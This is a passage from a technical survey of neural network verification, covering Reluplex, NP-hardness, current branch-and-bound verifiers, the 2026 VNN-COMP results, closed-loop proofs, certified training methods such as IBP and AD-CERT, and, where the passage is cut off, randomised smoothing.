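To check a property, Reluplex looks for an input that breaks it. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds. Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may fall outside the variables' permitted ranges. The method repeatedly picks a variable that is out of range and adjusts it, which may push others out of range. It stops when every variable is in range or when it can prove that no adjustment will help.

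A network's weights translate directly into linear equations, but its ReLUs do not. Solving a separate linear problem for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impractical, because 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore delays deciding whether each ReLU is active. It gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and temporarily allows f to differ from max(0, b). Once every variable is in range, it picks a ReLU for which f is not max(0, b) and corrects one of the two variables. It splits the problem into two cases, b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, only after correcting the same ReLU five times.

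Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. The search starts with every variable at 0:

1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y = f₁ + f₂, it raises f₁ to 0.5 as well.
3. The first ReLU is now wrong, with b₁ = 0 and f₁ = 0.5, so Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5.
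4. Since b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, x becomes 0.5 and b₂ becomes −0.5. The second ReLU then correctly gives 0.

Everything is now consistent, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting.

If x instead lies between −0.4 and 0.4, y cannot reach 0.5, but the ranges alone only limit y to 0.8, because each ReLU can output up to 0.4. Splitting on the first ReLU proves the tighter limit. If it is active, x is not negative, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and y is at most 0.4. If it is inactive, x is not positive, and y is again at most 0.4. In both cases, fixing the state of the first ReLU also fixed the second. Likewise, on the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the rest.

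### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions about two of the networks. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the others, the optimiser Gurobi, answered three within the four-hour limit. The team then checked each of the ten properties on the networks it was meant for.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
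|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar encounter: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
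| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
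| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network's output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce, and signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

The 35 violations of property 2 had a different explanation. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, so the property was stricter than the designers needed. Proofs also depend on the choice of property, because a network can satisfy a badly chosen one and still behave dangerously.

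The Reluplex paper also tested one network for robustness to small changes, using five arbitrary encounters and ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Reluplex proved the network robust at every tested radius for three of the five encounters. For another, it showed that the largest safe radius was between 0.025 and 0.05. Proofs took much longer as the radius grew, and for one encounter the time rose from six seconds at 0.01 to four hours at 0.1.

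### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. They show that finding one can be hard by turning 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be hard, into a question about a network.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three alternatives each, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" is 1 − x. For a clause with alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU computes

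y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values for all n clauses. Its output can reach n only if some choice of inputs satisfies the whole formula, so a verifier that answers this question has solved the 3-SAT problem.

The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. The term that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose does not exclude x = 0.5, because the term is 0 there and their condition allows it to be 0. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 does leave only x = 0 and x = 1, because this term equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x from there on.

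Unless P = NP, no verifier can settle every question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This limit describes the worst case, and many real questions are much easier. The 2026 verification competition, reported by Ladner and colleagues, included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers settled all 100.

### How current verifiers work

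The leading verifiers now use branch and bound as their main tool, rather than the simplex method. Many run an attack first, since a counterexample makes the rest of the work unnecessary.

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, in the 2026 competition as a baseline. It runs the PGD attack and then tries two kinds of bound, without splitting the problem into smaller cases. On the aircraft networks, PGD found 38 of the 47 violations, and the bounds proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

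Both kinds are linear bounds. Unlike interval arithmetic, they keep track of how neurons depend on the same input, by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, then for any slope α from 0 to 1,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its corner. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign is already linear and needs no approximation. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each unstable ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound, until it has a linear function of the network's inputs, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute.

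Network B, the one-input example for which interval arithmetic was inconclusive, shows why the slope matters. Its margin is 1.2 − 2δ + 4·ReLU(δ − 0.5), with δ between −1 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives

1.2 − 2δ + 4α(δ − 0.5) = (1.2 − 2α) + (4α − 2)δ,

whose minimum is 1.2 − 2α − |4α − 2|. With α = 0 this is −0.8, no better than interval arithmetic, and with α = 1 it is −2.8. But with α = 0.5 the two δ terms cancel and the bound is 0.2, which proves the property without any splitting.

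In a real network, every unstable ReLU needs a slope, and the verifier α,β-CROWN improves all the slopes together by gradient ascent. If this search stalls, the bound is looser than it could be but still valid, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. An attack also follows gradients, but if it stalls, an evaluator may conclude that a vulnerable network is robust.

When the best bound is still negative, the verifier splits the problem. Ladner and colleagues describe two ways to do this. On small problems, the verifier PyRAT divides the input ranges, which is practical for a network with five inputs. On larger networks, it splits on unstable ReLUs instead, as one would for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

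Splitting on a ReLU adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0, and the β in α,β-CROWN stands for a way of using it. On the branch of Network B where z = δ − 0.5 is not negative, the margin is 2δ − 0.8. If the verifier ignores the condition and lets δ run from −1 to 1, the lower bound is −2.8. It can instead subtract βz from the margin, for some β ≥ 0. Since z is not negative on this branch, the subtraction can only lower the margin, so any lower bound on the new expression is also valid for the original:

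2δ − 0.8 − β(δ − 0.5).

With β = 2 the δ terms cancel again and leave 0.2. The verifier can search for good values of β as it does for α, and a graphics processor can bound many branches at once. The developers of α,β-CROWN describe a further step, which removes parts of a branch where the property already holds, in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. On one set of control problems, this step cut the running time by more than half.

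### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verifiers took part in the 2026 competition, on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. For each benchmark, the organisers added up each verifier's points, including heavy penalties for wrong answers, and rescaled the totals so that the best verifier scored 100. The maximum score across all benchmarks was therefore 2,400.

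| Verifier | Score | Instances settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2024 and 2025. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

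The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 aircraft networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, which makes 186 instances. The time limit was 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

The published times identify instances only by number, but their order and results closely match the ten properties in sequence. On that reading, property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time, and property 7, on which Reluplex also timed out in 2017, is false. α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample to property 7, an encounter with an unnecessary strong turn that SuperSimple's PGD attack had missed. It also proved property 9 in 2.2 seconds, while Reluplex took 28 hours. Some of this speedup comes from nine years of better hardware.

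Most of the 47 violations do not point to new dangers. Six are violations of properties 3 and 4, and they occur in the same three networks that Katz and colleagues left out when they checked those properties. These networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, so there is less need for an alert. Another 39 violate property 2, which the designers had decided not to require. Five of those 39 are harder to dismiss because they occur in networks for which the previous advisory was already "clear of conflict", so a tendency to repeat the last advisory cannot explain them.

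The two sets of results also disagree slightly. Katz and colleagues checked 36 networks for property 2, and Reluplex reported violations on 35. In the 2026 competition the number of violations was 34, and at least five verifiers agreed that the property holds for each of the other two networks. Rounding errors in Reluplex or a small change in how the competition encoded the property could explain the difference.

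Image classifiers remain much harder to verify, even when their developers trained them to be robust and easy to verify. Kaulen trained six such classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. It failed to settle 5% of the 60,000 cases, and 14% of those for the worst network. He then chose 60 cases for the competition, more than half of which had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. On two older benchmarks of larger classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 80% and 88.5% of the instances. Its developers had proposed both benchmarks and left out the cases that a simple linear bound could prove.

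The α,β-CROWN team also contributed SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck in 39. The results show that a full verifier can find failures that PGD misses, but because the cases are artificial, they don't show how often PGD misses failures in ordinary networks.

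A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark for vision transformers, which are image networks with more complicated operations than ReLUs. α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better suited to these networks, but the competition cannot confirm that. When two verifiers disagree, the proof counts as correct unless the verifier reporting a violation produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's creators removed every image on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Marabou, a verifier from a team that included two of Reluplex's inventors, had already given unsound results on this benchmark, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) mention in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

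### Properties that compare two encounters

Each of the 2017 properties concerns one run of one network, but some useful requirements compare two runs. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove for every encounter, not just a few chosen ones, that a small change to the encounter could not change the scores by much. To do this, they had to place two copies of the network side by side, which doubled the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks.

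The competition's first specification language, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express such a requirement directly. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows nonlinear conditions and can refer to several networks or several runs of the same one. It also has a formal grammar, whereas verifiers had previously differed in what they accepted.

Two new benchmarks use version 2.0 on the aircraft networks. One tests monotonicity, which usually means that raising an input must never lower the output. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties. The other, "isomorphic", also has 50 instances, of which α,β-CROWN proved 46 and refuted four. The benchmarks' creators had not yet sent descriptions of them to Ladner and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the violations matter for safety.

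### From one advisory to a whole flight

All these proofs concern a single decision. But an aircraft receives a series of advisories, and each turn changes the encounter before the next advisory. Open-loop verification checks the network alone, while closed-loop verification checks it together with the system it controls.

A network could satisfy property 3 without keeping the aircraft safe. The property forbids only the advisory "clear of conflict", so a network could satisfy it by alternating between left and right turn advisories while the aircraft flew almost straight on. The property also applies very late. At 1,800 feet and the lowest speeds it covers, two aircraft flying head-on would meet in 0.93 seconds. A strong turn begun at once would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, safety depends on earlier advisories, which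 property 3 does not cover.

A closed-loop proof would also have to follow the system as it switches between networks, since each new advisory determines which network gives the next one. It would need assumptions about how the intruder flies, how accurate the sensors are and how quickly the aircraft responds. Katz and colleagues point to earlier work that analyzed an ACAS X lookup table to find regions where no collision could occur. They suggest combining this analysis with Reluplex to prove that the networks' advice avoids collisions, but they did not attempt it.

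Closed-loop proofs do exist for simpler systems. One approach reduces an endless series of decisions to a property of a single step. An engineer, or a second neural network, marks out a set of states that should be safe. The verifier then has to prove two statements:

- No state in the set breaks the safety rule.
- From every state in the set, the controller's next action leads to another state in the set.

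If both statements are true, a system that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely. The competition benchmark cersyve contains 12 problems of this kind. It combines the controller and the equations of motion into one large network, so that an ordinary verifier can check both statements. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The systems are small, with states described by two to six numbers.

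Another benchmark concerns a network that stabilises a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must keep falling as the drone settles. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12, while no other verifier proved any. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so that the whole problem consists of ReLUs. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only if that imitation is accurate enough.

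## Image classifiers trained so that robustness can be proved

Image classifiers are usually too large for a verifier to check after ordinary training, unlike the collision-avoidance networks. Mądry's PGD-trained network resists strong attacks, but the ranges a verifier computes for it are too wide to prove much. Certified training avoids this problem by producing networks whose worst case is easy to bound.

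PGD training and certified training approach the highest loss in the ball from opposite sides:

loss under attack ≤ highest loss in the ball ≤ computed bound.

PGD training lowers the left-hand quantity, and certified training lowers the right-hand one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of an error that PGD missed. They attacked a handwritten 8 with 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starts at ε = 0.1, and a small network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a 2.

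### Passing a box through a layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the interval arithmetic used on Network B to every layer during training. The arithmetic is easiest when each range is written in terms of its centre μ and radius r, so that it runs from μ − r to μ + r.

A unit in a linear layer computes Σwⱼxⱼ + b. Write each input as xⱼ = μⱼ + dⱼ, where dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. The output is then

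(Σwⱼμⱼ + b) + Σwⱼdⱼ.

The bracket is the output at the centre of the box. The remaining sum is largest when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as wⱼ, which makes it Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ, and its lowest value is the negative of that. For a whole layer with weight matrix W,

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so a range from l to u becomes a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

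Take two inputs with centres 0.6 and 0.4 and radius 0.1, and a layer with two units:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3)

Before the ReLU, the first unit has centre 0.8 and radius 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The second has centre −0.1 and radius 0.2, so its value lies between −0.3 and 0.1. The ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and clips the second to between 0 and 0.1.

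Suppose the margin is h₁ − 6h₂. Its lower bound is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive, although its true minimum is 0.5. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which occurs at the corner (0.5, 0.5), with the highest value of h₂, which occurs at (0.7, 0.3), and no single input gives both.

If w is the weight on h₂, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.1w. Certified training raises this bound by reducing w. At w = 4 the bound is 0.1, which proves the property, although the true minimum is still 0.5. The network has become easier to verify but no more robust. PGD training might never reduce w, because if the attack settles at (0.5, 0.5), where h₂ is 0, the loss does not depend on w.

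### The worst-case loss

At the end of the network, IBP gives a range for each label's score. Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case scores ẑ, in which the correct label has the lowest score in its range and every other label has the highest. They train on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on these scores:

κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y).

They also merge the last linear layer with the subtraction that gives the margin. Two labels' scores depend on the same hidden units, so subtracting the scores before computing ranges lets some of that dependence cancel.

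Training on this loss from the start is unstable because the ranges in an untrained network are very wide. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower κ to ½ and raise ε to its full value. They found that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. The final training radius can also be larger than the test radius. For example, they trained the MNIST network that they tested at ε = 0.3 with a radius of 0.4.

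IBP needs about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD.

### Intervals against convex relaxation

The main rival method in 2018, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, uses tighter bounds. It encloses each unstable ReLU in a convex shape, so finding the worst case becomes a linear optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly for every training image would be too slow, so Wong and Kolter use its dual, a related problem in which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid bound. The result is the same as enclosing the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). Even so, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) notes that such methods can multiply training time by hundreds.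 On the small MNIST network above, each pass took two minutes.

Gowal and colleagues compared the methods by verified error, the share of test images without a proof of robustness (100% minus certified accuracy). They used the published figures for Wong and Kolter's approach and also retrained it.

| Data and ε | IBP | Convex relaxation, published | Convex relaxation, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
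| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.23% | 3.67% | 3.01% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.05% | 43.10% | 26.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.98% | 46.11% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.96% | 78.22% | 79.21% |

IBP was far better at the larger radii and slightly worse at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues checked their own networks with an exact solver, limited to ten minutes per image, and counted any image it couldn't settle in that time as an error. At the larger radii, the solver hardly improved on plain intervals, because training had made this crude bound nearly exact for the network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone gave a verified error of 68.44%, half a percentage point above the solver's figure.

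IBP training reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The IBP network trained for ε = 8/255 misclassified 50.51% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255, IBP produced the first network with non-trivial proofs, but its verified error was 93.87%. It misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered photographs, compared with 48.84% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

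### Why looser bounds trained better

A tighter bound is closer to the true worst case, so training on it should work better. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this with five kinds of bound in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They measured tightness by how much each bound could prove about an ordinary MNIST network across a range of radii. Then they trained a new network with each bound and measured its certified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

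| Bound | Tightness | Loss without jumps | Simple dependence on weights | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox (exact for stable ReLUs, intervals for the rest) | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) (intervals inside, linear bounds at the end) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound) | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
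| CROWN (linear bounds throughout) | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

Their explanation is in the two middle columns. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever fits its range better. A tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a weight. For w just below 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and the lower bound is 1, which is the true minimum. For w just above 0, it uses slope 1 and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The interval bound is 1 in both cases. Gradient descent cannot account for such a jump, because the gradient on one side gives no information about the value on the other.

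DeepZ has no jumps, but its slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights of earlier layers, and these fractions compound from layer to layer. Jovanović and colleagues examined how the final bound changes as the first layer's weights move in a straight line. The bound is piecewise linear with IBP, but with DeepZ it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree could, in the worst case, reach 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Such functions tend to have many local optima where training can get stuck.

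The table shows only a correlation across five methods. In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals either smoothly or in steps. The stepped version was always tighter. At one setting, the smooth version reached 73.4% certified accuracy and a version with few steps reached 78.3%, so tightness helped. With a thousand times as many steps, accuracy fell to 11.3%, about what a network gets by answering with the same digit every time. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but removing one fault usually introduced another, and no repaired bound beat IBP.

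### Mixing attacks and bounds

The best later methods still use IBP but rely on it less. An interval bound over the full ball overstates the worst case and an attack understates it, so combining them may give a closer estimate than either alone.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks the box. It runs PGD to find a damaging point, places a small box of radius λε around it (moved inwards if necessary to stay inside the ball), and passes only that box through the network. At λ = 1 this is IBP, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes PGD training. MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues in 2024, adds the two losses:

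(1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP.

Suppose the PGD loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 20. With α = 0.01, the mixture is 0.695, so training still favors narrower ranges, but the IBP loss doesn't dominate the total.

Neither mixture is a valid upper bound, so a low training loss does not prove robustness. After training, a verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to prove robustness over the full ball.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the PGD part of the mixture. Their method, AD-CERT, starts with a "teacher", a PGD-trained network with the same architecture. The new network, the "student", sees an attacked image and learns to output the probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered one. With P for these probabilities, KL for a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and x_adv for the attacked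 image, the loss is

(1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_IBP.

Ordinary adversarial training rewards a larger margin however large it already is, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's score for "cat" should exceed its score for "dog" by ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this target makes a smoother objective to combine with the bound.

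The weight α still matters a great deal. On Tiny ImageNet, lowering it raised accuracy steadily, both with and without an attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once α was too low to keep the network's ranges narrow.

### What provability costs in accuracy

Melis and colleagues report results for both student and teacher, which gives a fair comparison because the architecture is the same. These are their CIFAR-10 figures:

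| ε | Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |

At ε = 2/255, making robustness provable lowered ordinary accuracy by 9 points and accuracy under attack by 4 points. At ε = 8/255, the drops were 20 and 5 points. On MNIST the drop was less than one point, and at ε = 0.3 the student was more accurate than the teacher under attack.

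The "about 0%" entries are based on only ten images per teacher. Melis and colleagues tried to verify these images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and proved none of them robust. That result is compatible with a true figure of 10% or even 20%, but not with one near the student's 65% at the smaller radius.

The gap to the best adversarially trained network is much larger. RobustBench's leading entry at 8/255 is about 40 points above AD-CERT without an attack and 37 points above it under AutoAttack. Much of that gap comes from the leader's size and extra training data, and the comparison with the teacher suggests that provability accounts for only part of it. But certified training has so far gained less from size, and Jovanović and colleagues note that larger networks had brought only marginal improvements.

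### How tuning changes the ranking

Published comparisons between certified training methods are not reliable to the two decimal places they report. CC-DIST, another method that learns from a teacher model, had 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255 in its own paper, but 59.80% when Melis and colleagues retrained it with their teacher model.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that the usual comparison is also flawed, because every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report only one choice of settings. They instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results that no other setting beats on both measures. They ran the same search for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, with 300 training runs per method on each benchmark, and checked the best networks with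 α,β-CROWN.

Retuning showed that the older methods were better than earlier papers had reported. For CROWN-IBP, which moves from linear bounds to intervals during training, retuning raised the best certified accuracy at 2/255 from 57.11% to 60.94%, and ordinary accuracy from 67.60% to 76.33%. The methods had been underrated partly because later researchers had dropped a step that turned out to help, the gradual shift from ordinary to worst-case loss.

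Which method did best then depended on the measure. At 2/255, SABR had the highest ordinary accuracy, and one of its networks reached 81.96% ordinary accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed only modestly. Retuned IBP, the 2018 method, reached 35.35% certified accuracy, half a percentage point below AD-CERT.

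These results also weaken the claim that AD-CERT is the best method for ReLU networks, which Melis and colleagues based on older figures for competing methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuned MTL-IBP had slightly higher ordinary accuracy than AD-CERT but lower certified accuracy (64.54% against 65.08%). Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise, because repeating a training run could change the result by that much. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, retuned SABR beat AD-CERT on both ordinary accuracy (40.61% against 40.06%) and certified accuracy (28.86% against 28.19%), and MTL-IBP had 30.67% certified accuracy. AD-CERT might also improve if someone tuned it with the same search.

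All these numbers are probably somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to allow comparison. When they instead tuned on a fifth of the training images, set aside for this purpose, every front at 2/255 was worse, though having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop. The proofs remain valid for the test images, but a verifier could likely certify a smaller share of new images.

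### A contrary result on CIFAR-10

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, reach the opposite conclusion about which training makes verification easier. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.006, they report 67% verified accuracy for a PGD-trained network and 1% for an IBP-trained one. They argue that IBP suits simple data such as MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10, perhaps because CIFAR-10 images have four times as many inputs.

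Their radii run from 0.001 to 0.008, or from about a quarter of a step to two steps on the 255-step brightness scale. At the largest radius, which is roughly the smaller of the two standard radii, the PGD-trained network scored 58% and the IBP-trained network scored 0%. In the benchmark figures that Melis and colleagues cite, plain IBP certifies 55.99% at 2/255. The number of inputs cannot explain IBP's 0% score, since Gowal and colleagues obtained proofs on images with 12,288 inputs, four times as many as CIFAR-10 images have.

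The training is a more likely cause. Deshmukh and colleagues trained the PGD network at 8/255 and the IBP network at only 2/255. They describe gradually increasing the weight of the worst-case loss, but they don't mention gradually increasing ε, which Gowal and colleagues had found to be essential. Their networks are also unusual in being small, fully connected and recursive. The same layers process the data repeatedly, so the intervals can widen on each pass. The IBP network did no better than an ordinarily trained one at any CIFAR-10 radius, which suggests that the certified training had not worked.

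The measurements also have problems. On MNIST, the IBP network's verified accuracy rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. This is impossible for one network on the same images, because a proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one. Testing on different random samples of 512 images could not produce a 60-point difference by chance. On CIFAR-10, the PGD network has 94% verified accuracy at ε = 0.001. Under the paper's definition, a verified image is also correctly classified, so this small network would have to be more accurate than RobustBench's leader. The percentages may count only images that the network already classified correctly.

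*Veriphi* is therefore weak evidence against certified training. It also finds that PGD training makes small networks easier to verify at small radii than ordinary training does. This more modest finding is plausible and fits the exact verification results on small MNIST networks, where Reluplex finished far more searches on the PGD-trained network than on the ordinary one.

### A limit of the methods or a cost of the bounds

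Researchers disagree about whether the accuracy gap will close. Some think that suitable networks exist but training fails to find them. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and colleagues that networks certified with plain intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. If so, intervals alone do not force a network to be inaccurate.

Jovanović and colleagues also prove that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best network for the tighter bound certifies at least as many images as the best network for the looser one. This is because, on the looser bound's best network, the tighter bound certifies every image that the looser one does. In their MNIST experiment, training with hBox produced a network with 83.7% of images certified. But hBox is always tighter than IBP, so it would certify at least 86.8% of the images on the IBP-trained network.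 Gradient descent therefore did not find the best network for hBox.

The other view is that keeping intervals narrow limits any network of realistic size. The rule r′ = |W|r leaves few ways to do it. Training can shrink the weights, or it can push a unit's input below zero everywhere in the ball, so that the ReLU outputs exactly 0 and the range has no width. Such a unit keeps the bound tight but no longer responds to changes in the image. Lyu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that most units became permanently inactive during IBP training, and warned that this could reduce what the network can represent. The error in interval bounds also grows with depth, which puts the deep networks that do best in ordinary classification at a disadvantage.

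The theorems allow both views to be true. Baader's result is about what some network can do, and it doesn't guarantee that the network is small enough to build or that training would find it. The inactive units could be a result of the training method rather than a necessity.

Progress at 2/255 supports the first view. Since plain IBP, better training has raised ordinary accuracy from about 67% to about 80%, and certified accuracy from 56% to 65%, on the same kind of network. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed, as expected if the bounds themselves were the obstacle. However, a different kind of provable classifier, SortNet, exceeds 36% at that radius, with 40.39% certified accuracy. It uses distance calculations instead of ReLU layers, so its outputs can never change faster than its inputs. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, 8 points lower than AD-CERT's.

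## Classifiers certified by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing proves robustness without computing bounds through a network's layers. A developer takes any classifier f, called the base network, and defines a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the class c for which P[f(x + η) = c] is highest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

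N(0, σ²I) denotes noise drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a stronger guarantee for this construction than earlier papers had, and later work uses theirs. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are mostly below 3. A change that small barely alters the collection of noisy pictures that f receives.

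### Why the vote holds within a radius

Suppose f returns class A with probability at least p on noisy copies of x, and p is above one half. The theorem is that g returns A at x + δ for every δ with ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

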